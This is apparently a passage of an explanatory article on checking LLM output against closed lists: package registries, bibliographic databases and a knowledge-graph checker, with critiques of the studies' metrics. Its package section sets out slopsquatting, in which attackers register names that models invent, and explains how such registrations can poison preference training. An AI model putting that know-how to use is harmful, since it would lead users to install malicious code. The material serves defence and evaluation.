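A fifth of the flags disappeared. The age of the lists explains only 299 of them, about 4% of all flags, which were mentions of packages that already existed. In another 906 cases, the model had written a correct import statement, but the import name differs from the package name. A newer list would not have removed those flags. Flagging names that no registry accepts, such as those containing a space, made the models look worse than they were, but a checker that blocks these names does no harm because nobody could install them.

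The loss is smaller as a share of everything the model got right. Haiku's figures imply about 30,000 package mentions, of which about 29,000 were correct. The old lists falsely flagged 240 of these (0.8%), but only 51 (0.2%) because of the lists' age. Counting only the misses due to age, a list at least several months old still covered about 99.8% of the model's correct mentions, probably because models mostly suggest established packages that have been in the registries for years.

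The errors affect newer packages and were more common in npm. Of the 613 distinct npm names that Churilov checked live, 77 (13%) were names of packages that already existed when the model named them, compared with 84 of 1,851 (5%) for PyPI. An old list would probably cause more of these errors for an assistant that searches the web for recent packages, because that assistant would suggest new ones more often.

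### Import names and install names

A Python import statement names a module, a unit of code inside a package, and the module's name can differ from the package's. For example, programmers install the package opencv-python but import the module cv2. If a checker reads "import cv2" and looks for a package called cv2, it is testing a claim that the model did not make. This error occurs when the checker extracts the claim, so improving the registry's list cannot fix it.

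Churilov corrected for this with a public table of about 1,157 common import names. Rarer mismatches still count as inventions, so the corrected rates may be slightly too high. On Hillah and colleagues' everyday tasks, the only names missing from PyPI were cv2 and dateutil, both correct import names, so every flag on those tasks would have been false without a table of such differences.

Modules that come with the programming language cause a similar problem because they don't appear in any registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* and found that leaving these modules off the list raised the measured rate of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such cases among his flagged names, so the size of the error depends on how a study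 extracts names. PyPI lists every package that a user can install from it but not everything that a program can import, and a local closed-world declaration would state that limit.

A checker can also mistake ordinary words for package names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding assistant that retries when its checker flags a name. The checker's first version picked up words such as "github" from English sentences, and the main model used up all its attempts on 79% of prompts. On overlapping sets of prompts, a better extractor reduced this to 57%. Adding a table of 24 import names, along with a software update, reduced it to 30%.

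Such a table can make a checker less safe if the checker uses it before looking up the exact name. Suppose an outsider registers a package called cv2. A checker that translates cv2 into opencv-python before the lookup will approve the name, but a user who then runs "pip install cv2" will get the outsider's package. Raj and Sahu's checker therefore looks up the exact name first and consults the table only if PyPI has no entry.

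This order can lead the checker to flag correct code. When PyPI does have an entry, a second test judges the package by signs such as the number of maintainers and whether it links to its source code. Of the checker's 179 flags, 90 were for names that exist on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squatters or low-quality lookalikes. But 36 of those 90 flags were for "pil", and "import PIL" is the correct way to load a well-known package called Pillow. Many of the flags may therefore have been for correct code. A safer design treats import statements and install commands as different claims and uses the table only for imports. Churilov followed this rule, and still treated a name as suspect if it had appeared even once in an install command.

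### When outsiders can add to the list

An invented package name does little harm while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. But if somebody publishes malicious code under that name, users who follow the model's suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

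A check against the full registry offers little protection from this. It blocks the invented names that would have failed to install anyway, and it accepts the ones that somebody has since registered. The package does exist, so the check's result is correct, but the closed-world assumption concerns missing entries and gives no reason to trust the entries that are present. Only the operator can add entries to a timetable, and only the school can add them to a student register, but an attacker can add them to a public registry.

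For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues say that filtering against a full list of packages is an ineffective defence. They also note that their own list may already have contained malicious packages under invented names. The study would have counted those names as real, so its measured rates are lower bounds.

An early test by the researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people download packages with invented names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems, so the figure does not measure how many people followed a model's advice.

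Churilov measured how often outsiders register such names. Of the 2,282 distinct names invented by the five models he tested, someone had registered 25 (1.1%) about six months later. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and he did not inspect the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not proof of an attack.

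He could also test whether publishing invented names leads to more registrations, because he had accidentally made public a list containing names that all five models invent. The list stayed online from 30 April to 7 November 2026. One of the 104 names in this group (1.0%) was registered, about the same share as among the 2,178 other names. The main comparison matched the public names with similar unpublished ones, and found that none of the 87 public names and two of the 101 unpublished names were registered. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, although the groups are small and few people seem to have downloaded the list.

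At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously been used for malware. Ten were on PyPI, which has since removed the packages, so a lookup would now reject those names. The other 13 were on npm, which had replaced the malware with its own placeholder packages. The placeholders are harmless, but a simple lookup finds them and accepts the names even though they once belonged to malware.

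Registries can limit the problem by refusing certain names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier version of Churilov's list and concluded that an outsider could register 53 of the names. The others were unavailable. Some, for example, were on PyPI's list of prohibited names, and four were in a part of npm that belongs to another organisation.

Outsiders' registrations can also affect model training. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for code, checks the package names, and trains the model to favor the real ones and avoid the invented ones. It reduced the rate of invented names by 88%. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the check labels it as real and the training makes the model more likely to suggest it. Churilov's figures suggest that this would affect about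 1% of invented names after six months. An attacker who targeted the most frequently invented names could have a larger effect.

A checker can look at more than whether a package exists. Hillah and colleagues added rules that flag recently registered packages if, for example, the author field is empty. The rules added ten flags, all for two new packages that several models had used because the prompts named them. The researchers do not claim that either package is malicious, and the system gives each a probability of only 0.30, which is meant to prompt a review, not block the package. Counting these flags as errors lowers the checker's precision from 95.6% to 91.5%. Two packages are too few to show how well the rules separate attacks from ordinary new projects.

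### A full registry or a vetted list

A developer can check package names while the model is writing or after it has finished. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks them during writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the system detects the command "pip install", it prevents the model from choosing any token that could not lead to a name on its list. If the list contained only "flask" and "flake8", a model that had written "fla" could continue only toward one of those two. The model can end the name only once it matches an entry in full.

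With a list of 706,618 PyPI names, the system kept five small open models from producing any invented names in the "pip install" commands it monitors. Without the system, between 3% and 8% of their suggestions were invented. The design guarantees this result, but Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the list being correct and complete. The guarantee also covers only the monitored commands, so an invented name in a file of required packages would get through.

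The guarantee is stronger than what a developer gets by putting real package names into the prompt. Djire and colleagues tried that with their eight models in four programming languages, and the models invented package names less often in only 18 of the 32 combinations.

PackMonitor never lets the model abstain partway through a package name, so a model that was about to invent a package has to finish with a real one, which may be unsuitable or even a malicious lookalike. With a check after generation, the user can at least learn that the suggested package was not found. Liu and colleagues found that the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, did not change. But HumanEval problems involve writing short functions and seldom require installing anything, so the scores don't show whether the substituted packages suit the task.

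PackMonitor adds little delay, increasing the average time per answer by 7% to 28%, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Preparing a list of 700,000 names takes about 4.4 seconds and the result can be reused, so an operator could refresh the list every day. Checking names after the answer is written can take longer, because a rejected answer often has to be generated again. In Raj and Sahu's test, 114 of 300 prompts needed at least one more attempt, and 72 still had a flagged name at the end. But more than a third of those prompts were deliberately misleading, and the main model never ran out of attempts on the 20 ordinary data-engineering tasks.

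PackMonitor also works with a custom list, such as one of packages a company has reviewed. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective than a full registry, but they call it "blunt and reactive" because somebody has to keep verifying and updating it. They suggest popularity as one possible criterion for including a package. But in Lanyado's experiment, a package with an invented name and no useful function collected 30,000 downloads, so a reviewer who relied on download counts alone might have approved it.

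An older copy of the registry wrongly rejects genuine packages registered after the copy was made, but it also rejects any that an attacker has registered since. A copy made on the day Churilov's models gave their answers would still reject all 25 names that outsiders registered later. The table compares the three kinds of list, assuming that the reviewers of the vetted list make no mistakes.

| Suggested package | Live registry | Older copy of the registry | Vetted list |
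|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, never registered | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Invented name, registered after the copy was made | Accepts | Blocks | Blocks |
| Invented name, registered before the copy was made | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks |
| Genuine package, published after the copy was made | Accepts | Blocks | Blocks until reviewed |
| Genuine older package that nobody has reviewed | Accepts | Accepts | Blocks until reviewed |

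The last two rows show the main drawback of a vetted list. PyPI had about 857,000 names in July 2026, so a list of the 20,000 most popular would hold about 2% of them. It would cover a much larger share of useful suggestions, because programmers rely heavily on popular packages, but none of these studies measured that share. A company could estimate the loss by checking how many of the packages in its past projects are missing from its list.

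A company can lessen that problem by using both lists. It can accept a package on the vetted list, send one that is only in the public registry to a reviewer, and reject a name that is in neither. The reviewer then sees only packages that exist, and the company can tell the user whether a package does not exist or has not been approved there. Even an approved name does not cover everything that gets installed, because most packages automatically install others. Hillah and colleagues note that checking the name in the model's code cannot detect an attack on one of those.

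## References checked against bibliographic databases

A scholarly reference, like a package name, points to something that either exists or does not. Publishing a package on PyPI creates its entry there, but publishing a paper does not automatically put it in every bibliographic database. The organisations that run these databases gather records from publishers and websites, and they miss some works. A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence against a reference than against a package name.

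A reference also combines the claims that a work with a given title exists, that certain people wrote it, and that it appeared in a certain place and year. A model can get some of these right and others wrong. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 for prominent papers on fuzzing, a way of testing software with unexpected inputs. One answer gave the correct title, venue and year of a real paper but named five people who did not write it.

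### How a checker looks up a reference

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes an open-source tool that checks references against three databases. Crossref has records of more than 140 million works with a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register. Semantic Scholar indexes more than 200 million papers and is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref and many other sources.

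The tool removes formatting commands from the reference and queries Crossref for three candidates. If Crossref returns none, the tool queries Semantic Scholar. It then scores how well each candidate matches the reference. If the best score is below 70 out of 100, or if any detail doesn't match, the tool queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. It reports that the work exists if the match score is above 50.

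To compare two titles *a* and *b*, the tool ignores capitals and punctuation and computes:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one title into the other, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Suppose a reference gives a 40-letter title and a 40-letter subtitle, but the database has only the title. The similarity is 1 − 40/80, or 50%, although the reference is correct. Replacing one five-letter word in an 80-letter title with another keeps the similarity at about 94% or more, even if no paper has the new title.

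The author score is the share of the authors in the database record whose family names appear in the reference. When the titles agree closely but the authors do not, the tool uses this formula:

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A real title with entirely wrong authors gets 100 − 50 = 50. The tool then deducts 20 points for the author mismatch and another 10 to 20 for each name it flags as possibly invented.

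Comparing databases can also cast doubt on real authors. In the published pseudocode, the tool confirms an author only if all three databases list them, and reports the rest as potentially fabricated. If OpenAlex has no record of a cited work, the tool therefore reports all of its authors. The paper's text describes a milder rule, which flags authors who appear in only one database.

### Why real works go unmatched

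Many errors arise before the lookup, when a program extracts the references from a PDF. The program has to find where the author list ends and the title begins, which depends on the citation style. Stringhini and Blackburn found existing extraction programs unreliable, so they wrote rules for 20 styles for their own checker, Hallucinator. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes found only about 10 references in papers that had 50, because it lost those on later pages. A checker cannot catch false references that the extraction program has lost.

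Other works are missing from the databases themselves. According to Abbonato, Crossref may lack preprints (papers released before peer review), regional journals and older publications. Stringhini and Blackburn found that technical reports were often missing from all of their sources, as were some publishers in fields such as law and the social sciences. Databases also commonly lack non-English journals. A newspaper article or a software manual can be a proper source without belonging in a scholarly database, so Hallucinator also searches the web and labels what it finds there as more weakly verified.

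Google Scholar covers more academic papers than any of these databases, but it blocks automated queries, so Hallucinator gives the user a link to look up each suspect reference by hand. Databases can also fail to respond. OpenAlex, for example, was down when Stringhini and Blackburn used their tool on the day of a conference deadline. As with a package registry, a checker should not count a failed query as a missing entry.

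Sometimes the database has the work but describes it wrongly. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, compared references in computing education papers with the records of ACM, a large computing society and publisher. They examined 828 apparent author mismatches by hand. In the largest group, 229 mismatches, the references in the PDFs were correct and ACM's data was wrong. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

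Databases also contain entries for works that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper listed as presented at ACL 2024, a language processing conference, but no such paper appeared there. Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists, so a false reference in one paper can produce an entry that seems to confirm the same reference in another. Unlike an attack on a package registry, this can happen without malice.

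### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were problematic. The problems included wrong titles, authors and venues, and DOIs that led nowhere, so not every problematic reference was made up.

| Tool | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Problematic references missed (of 33) | Share of flags that were right |
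|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 2 (6%) | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 15 (45%) | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 4 (12%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 9 (27%) | 31% |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 1 (3%) | 47% |

The two tools that missed the fewest problems also flagged about half of the real references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false flags even though it uses only three databases, all centred on computer science and related fields. Database coverage alone therefore does not explain the differences. Badalova and Mayr also blame faulty extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to the input format, and limits on database queries.

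The test set is small and comes from three documents, one of which contains 26 of the 33 problematic references. References in one document usually share a style, so a program that misreads one may misread many. Even without allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for CheckIfExist's rate of false flags runs from about 37% to 59%.

RefChecker's developers, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), report very different results in *Phantom References*. They ran the tool on accepted papers from four computing conferences and found that usually less than 1% of references were likely invented. They counted only references that cite nonexistent works or get the author list substantially wrong, ignored differences in year or venue, and searched the web again for unresolved cases. Counting every flag from a tool that flags half of all real references would have given a much higher figure.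 What a user counts as a flag can therefore matter as much as the choice of tool.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CiteAudit*, with 2,889 real references and 467 false ones from actual papers. GPTZero, a commercial checker, flagged 47% of the real references and missed 28% of the false ones. The researchers' own system searches the web and, if necessary, Google Scholar, then uses a language model to compare the details. It flagged 149 real references (5.2%) and missed 23 false ones (4.9%). Shi and colleagues built both the system and the test, so these results need independent confirmation.

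A second test used 3,586 real references from official bibliographic records. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of them, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the real references taken from papers. A tool that does well on clean records may therefore do badly on references as authors write them.

### Estimating a total without judging single references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references are invented but did not identify which ones. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

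The researchers first searched for each title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They checked the rest by hand and found that the usual causes were non-academic sources and badly extracted titles. Using a language model to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic references cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, and better title extraction cut it to 1.54%. The researchers then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers that cited the same title, so an invented title that several authors had copied could pass.

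Some real works remained unmatched even then. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, before language models came into wide use. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that level as the rate of ordinary errors and attribute only the later increase to language models. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

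The excess of unmatched references indicates roughly how many are invented, but not which ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 139 do now. About 39 of them are probably invented, so with no other evidence, each of the 139 has a 28% chance of being invented. When Zhao and colleagues study who cites invented works, they give each unmatched reference a probability of this kind instead of classifying it as real or invented.

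The method assumes that ordinary errors would have continued at their earlier rate, which could be wrong if, for example, authors now cite more sources that the databases do not cover. Two other findings support the researchers' explanation. Fields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing tend to have higher rates of invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The authors named in the invented references are 22% less likely to match any known researcher.

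The estimate doesn't count references that combine a real title with false details. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that these are relatively few, but they can be common in a sample checked by hand. Of the 30 invented references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 were entirely fabricated and 17 combined a real title with false details. All 17 listed invented or wrongly credited authors.

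İlter (2026) examined 5,514 references in 50 recent surveys of AI research and classed 17.0% as "phantoms" because they could not be traced. This rate is more than 40 times the one Zhao and colleagues found for arXiv. The samples differ, which may explain some of the gap. But all 50 surveys appeared after August 2024, so there is no earlier baseline for estimating how many references would have been untraceable without language models.

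### What a flag means when inventions are rare

The arXiv rate makes it possible to work out how a checker would perform on an ordinary collection of papers. Of 10,000 references, 0.39% fabricated means 39 false ones and 9,961 real ones. With CheckIfExist's error rates from Badalova and Mayr's test, the results are:

fabricated references caught = 39 × 31/33 ≈ 37

real references flagged = 9,961 × 34/71 ≈ 4,770

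Only about one in 130 flagged references would be fabricated. In the test itself, about half of the tool's flags were right, because nearly a third of the references were problematic. The one-in-130 figure is only a rough guide, because the error rates behind it come from a small test with a broader definition of a bad reference.

A better tool reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the error rates of Shi and colleagues' system, a checker would again catch about 37 fabricated references and flag about 514 real ones, so one flag in 15 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 0.4% of real references.

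Large screenings have produced similar results. Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences and flagged at least one reference in 2,950 of them. They confirmed by hand that 295 of the flagged papers, or 10%, contained a non-existent reference. This share rose with the number of flagged references, from 5% of papers with one to 61% of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. An extraction error may affect one reference at random, but it seldom produces many flags in the same paper unless the whole list is in an unusual style. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 inventions among 464 suspects, or about 6%.

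A checker can look for contradictions as well as missing entries. In an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, an identifier for biomedical papers. They retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, they searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and called the reference fabricated only if all four lacked it.

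CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The automated system's precision was 91%, far higher than in the examples above. A wrong identifier is strong evidence of fabrication because registering a DOI creates its record. But the method did not cover the other 28 million or so references, and it would miss any fabricated reference without an identifier.

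### How conferences and arXiv act on flags

In 2026 ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited works that do not exist. According to ACL's program chairs, an automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the program committee then reviewed every flagged reference. The rejected papers have to go through the normal resubmission process. Stringhini and Blackburn report that the chairs of USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 papers in the first round of submissions, also for citing nonexistent works. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats invented references as a violation of its Code of Ethics and rejects such papers without review.

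Two other language-processing conferences, EMNLP 2026 and EACL 2027, arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submission. Under the policies that GPTZero and EACL describe, senior committee members examine each flag. A single "unverifiable" reference may lead to rejection, and the conference may bar all of the paper's authors from two editions. Taken literally, this wording applies a closed-world rule to incomplete databases, because a real technical report that appears in no index could be unverifiable. The fairness of the policy therefore depends on how thoroughly the committee searches.

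arXiv announced in May 2026 that authors who submit unchecked AI output would face a one-year ban. Invented references are one example. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" and finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. Moderators look for the evidence, and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban, according to The Next Web. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, told Nature that moderators would consider appeals. In a reply on X, Dietterich acknowledged that both the screening and the moderators could be biased.

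Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in arXiv submissions had passed moderation under the earlier rules. Journals also miss many, since 85.3% of the unmatched references they traced from bioRxiv preprints were still in the published articles.

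There appears to be no well-documented case of a conference or arXiv punishing an author over a reference that proved to be real. Such cases would be hard to find, because venues publish little about individual decisions. ACL's statement, for example, doesn't include how many flags its reviewers overturned. Wrong flags, however, are well documented. When GPTZero scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, it flagged 90, and its staff confirmed an invented reference in only 50. If ICLR had acted on the flags alone, it would have made 40 wrong accusations.

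Researchers disagree about how venues should respond when a reference is confirmed to be invented. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties, because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar without using AI. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes. Stringhini and Blackburn call invented references scientific misconduct and argue that they cast doubt on the rest of the paper. ACL treats the inclusion of a non-existent reference as a violation whether a person or a model wrote it. Proof that a reference does not exist is enough for a venue to punish authors for failing to check their sources, but punishing them for using AI requires further evidence.

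Deciding what to do about an invented reference is harder once the paper has appeared. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* after the machine learning conference had taken place. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that a staff member had checked every flagged reference by hand. At least 53 accepted papers had an invented reference. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) discusses whether a conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain.

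### When a real source does not support the claim

Even a perfect reference checker verifies only that the cited work exists and that its bibliographic details are correct. Suppose a paper states that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a real trial that found no effect. The title, authors and DOI all match, so the reference passes even though the trial contradicts the claim.

Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit largely prevent invented references by retrieving real papers and using code to check each citation. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references and found that these tools almost never invent one. The remaining problems were real papers cited for claims they do not support, and small errors copied from the databases.

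Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Unsupported citations also predate language models. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that authors in computing education research sometimes misreported the conclusions of papers they cited. To catch such errors, a checker needs the text of the cited work and has to judge whether a passage in it means the same as the author's sentence, rather than only compare titles and names.

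## A knowledge graph that blocks every unlisted answer

A checker needs a list of facts to judge whether a statement is true, and not only whether its source exists. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) describe a strict closed-world checker that uses a knowledge graph as its list. It lets a language model's answer through only if the graph contains every claim in the answer. They report that the checker eliminates hallucination (false or invented output) in domains whose facts fit into a graph. However, its perfect scores result largely from how they defined the scores.

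### From question to verdict

The published algorithm works as follows:

1. Retrieve the part of the graph within three links of whatever the question is about.
2. Give it to a language model with the question, and let the model write an answer.
3. Extract the factual claims from the answer as triples.
4. Look up each triple in the graph. If one is missing, output "I don't know".
5. Test each triple against a set of logical constraints. If one breaks a constraint, output "I don't know".
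6. If every triple passes, show the user the model's answer.

Suppose a user asks how long the Colorado River is. The graph gives its length as 2334000.0 metres, and the model writes that the river is 2,334 km long. The extractor turns this into the triple (Colorado River, length, 2334000). The checker finds the triple in the graph, confirms that it breaks no constraint, and shows the answer. If the model had rounded the length to 2,330 km, the triple would not be in the graph and the user would see "I don't know".

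The published lookup code tests only whether the triple is in the graph, so an earlier step has to normalise the number and the name. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the system cannot resolve an ambiguous name such as "Colorado".

The constraints are in SHACL, a standard language for rules about graph data. The paper lists seven. For example, a river's length must be positive, its source must be higher than its mouth, and anything listed as a tributary must itself be a river. The graph's download page, *Rivers Knowledge Graph with Formal Ontology and Constraints*, gives a total of 15.

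One failed claim blocks the whole answer, including any correct claims in it. The user sees the same "I don't know" whether the claim was missing from the graph or broke a constraint.

### The test on rivers and philosophers

Ackermann and Emanuilov took data on 9,538 rivers from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Their graph has 118,047 triples, or about 12 per river. They also produced 17,726 multiple-choice questions with five options each. They compared the checker with language models working alone, two versions of a small model with extra training, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers.

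| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on river facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved passages | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

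The two systems with retrieval did about equally well. They also reported these results for the Licensing Oracle:

- Its abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, was 1.0.
- It gave no false answers to questions whose answers the graph did not support.
- All the answers it let through on questions the graph did support were correct.
- It rejected 50% of the claims that broke a constraint.

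A second test used 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which others. Accuracy was 89.0%, again with an abstention precision of 1.0 and no false answers on unsupported questions.

The systems did not answer the same questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each condition only once, and they do not treat the 0.4-point gap between the two retrieval systems as meaningful. Both trained versions of Gemma scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring as well as with the training. The comparison also lacks a version with graph retrieval but no checker, so it cannot separate the checker's effect from the graph's.

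### Scores that are perfect by definition

Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not imply the claim:

abstention precision = abstentions on claims the graph does not imply / all abstentions

The checker abstains when a claim is missing from the graph, and an abstention counts as appropriate under the same condition. The paper's written definition also counts abstentions on claims that break a constraint. As long as the program runs correctly, every abstention by the checker therefore counts as appropriate, whatever the facts about rivers. The model trained to abstain scored 56.7% on this measure, but it had to decide without seeing the graph used to score it.

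The second perfect score has a similar cause:

false-answer rate = unsupported questions answered wrongly / all unsupported questions

A question is unsupported if the graph does not contain its answer. The checker blocks any claim that is not in the graph, so it blocks every answer to an unsupported question, whether right or wrong. The rate of unblocked responses to these questions can rise above zero only if the extraction fails or the model responds with a listed fact that does not answer the question.

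Abstention precision and false-answer rate can both be perfect even if the checker never answers a question. With an empty graph, it would have no triples to match and would block every factual claim, so its abstention precision would be 1.0 and its false-answer rate zero.

The scoring also counts false rejections as appropriate abstentions. The source data in *Licensing Oracle (experiments)*, a collection of the project's datasets, has no length for Abiaca Creek in Mississippi. If the graph has none either, the checker has to block a model's answer even when it gives the creek's true length. If 60 of 100 blocked claims were true, abstention precision would still be 1.0. Measuring false rejections would require checking the blocked claims against an independent source, such as a national survey of rivers.

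In the river test, the Licensing Oracle answered 14,808 of 16,626 questions correctly, so this loss was at most 1,818 answers. If the Oracle gave no wrong answers, all 1,818 remaining questions ended in "I don't know", but Ackermann and Emanuilov do not report how many of those abstentions blocked a correct answer. Ordinary retrieval gave 2,502 answers that were not correct, about one in ten. Turning errors like these into abstentions would be a benefit, and the test would have been better evidence of it if both systems had answered the same questions.

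The 50% figure for constraint violations is harder to interpret. The algorithm's lookup rejects any claim missing from the graph, so a claim that violates a constraint can pass the lookup only if the graph contains it. If the figure describes the whole checker, half of the contradictory claims were in the graph and the constraints failed to catch them. If it describes the constraint test alone, the lookup may have blocked the claims that test missed. The paper does not specify which of these the figure describes, or how many claims the researchers tested.

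In a follow-up, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov say an abstention precision of 1.0 means that every answer the checker permitted was correct, but abstention precision covers only the answers the checker blocked. They also use the results to dispute the view of OpenAI researchers that hallucination comes mainly from tests that reward guessing.

### Errors that can still get through

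An exact lookup makes wrong matches rare, so the share of accepted claims that are false depends mainly on the extractor and the graph's entries. Ackermann and Emanuilov assume in their evaluation that extraction is perfect. They warn that a faulty extractor could produce a wrong triple that happens to be in the graph, or miss a valid claim and cause a needless abstention. But in their published algorithm, a missed claim reaches the user unchecked, as it does in Gupta's system.

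The graph can also be wrong. A language model filled in about 15% of its attributes, mainly alternative names and some measurements. If one in ten of those values were wrong, 1.5% of all attributes would be wrong for that reason alone. A model answering a question may repeat the same mistake, and the checker would then confirm it. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this circularity and recommend testing against human-curated sources.

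The source data contains other errors. Although the project describes its rivers as American, the data includes several in Abkhazia and the country of Georgia. One of these, the Aapsta, flows into the Black Sea according to its text summary, but its mouth is listed as "Georgia (country)" in one row and "Abkhazia" in another. If the graph inherited these values, the checker would accept the claim that the Aapsta flows into Georgia and block the claim that it flows into the Black Sea.

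Some of the test's answers conflict with the data. The questions, which are also in *Licensing Oracle (experiments)*, give 25.7 km as the correct length of the Abagadasset River in Maine. The river's text summary agrees, but its length field contains 21,758 metres. In five of the first nine questions about length, the answer marked correct differs from the length field. If the graph uses those fields, the checker should block these answers even though the test counts them as correct.

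Other questions are about facts that have no field, such as who Abbe Creek was named after or when Abrams Creek was poisoned. By a rough count, this is true of 16 of the 52 questions about the first 26 rivers. The answers appear only in the rivers' text summaries, which an exact search for a triple would not use. If the proportion were similar for the other rivers, a system with a strict checker could answer at most about 69% of the questions, far below the reported 89.1%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. The final test may have used a different mix of questions, or the accuracy figure may count the model's answers before the checker blocked any.

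### When a strict checker is justified

Ackermann and Emanuilov limit their guarantee to domains with complete, formally structured knowledge. They accept that the checker can confirm only what is in the graph, and that it will abstain more if the graph is incomplete or its facts change often. They present this as a deliberate choice of precision over coverage, suited to fields such as medicine and law, where a false answer can be harmful. They also suggest combining the checker with ordinary retrieval to answer more questions.

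This is a reasonable defence of the design, since a user who needs a reliable answer may prefer "I don't know" to a guess. But it does not show that the tested domains are complete. An owner could plausibly declare that a list of the states a river crosses is complete, but the river data has many empty fields. Listing everyone who influenced Immanuel Kant is even harder, because there is no fixed standard for what counts as influence.

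A constraint can also be wrong about the domain. Ackermann and Emanuilov give overlapping lifespans as an example of a constraint on philosophical influence. Applied strictly, this constraint would reject the claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who was born more than 1,500 years after Aristotle's death.

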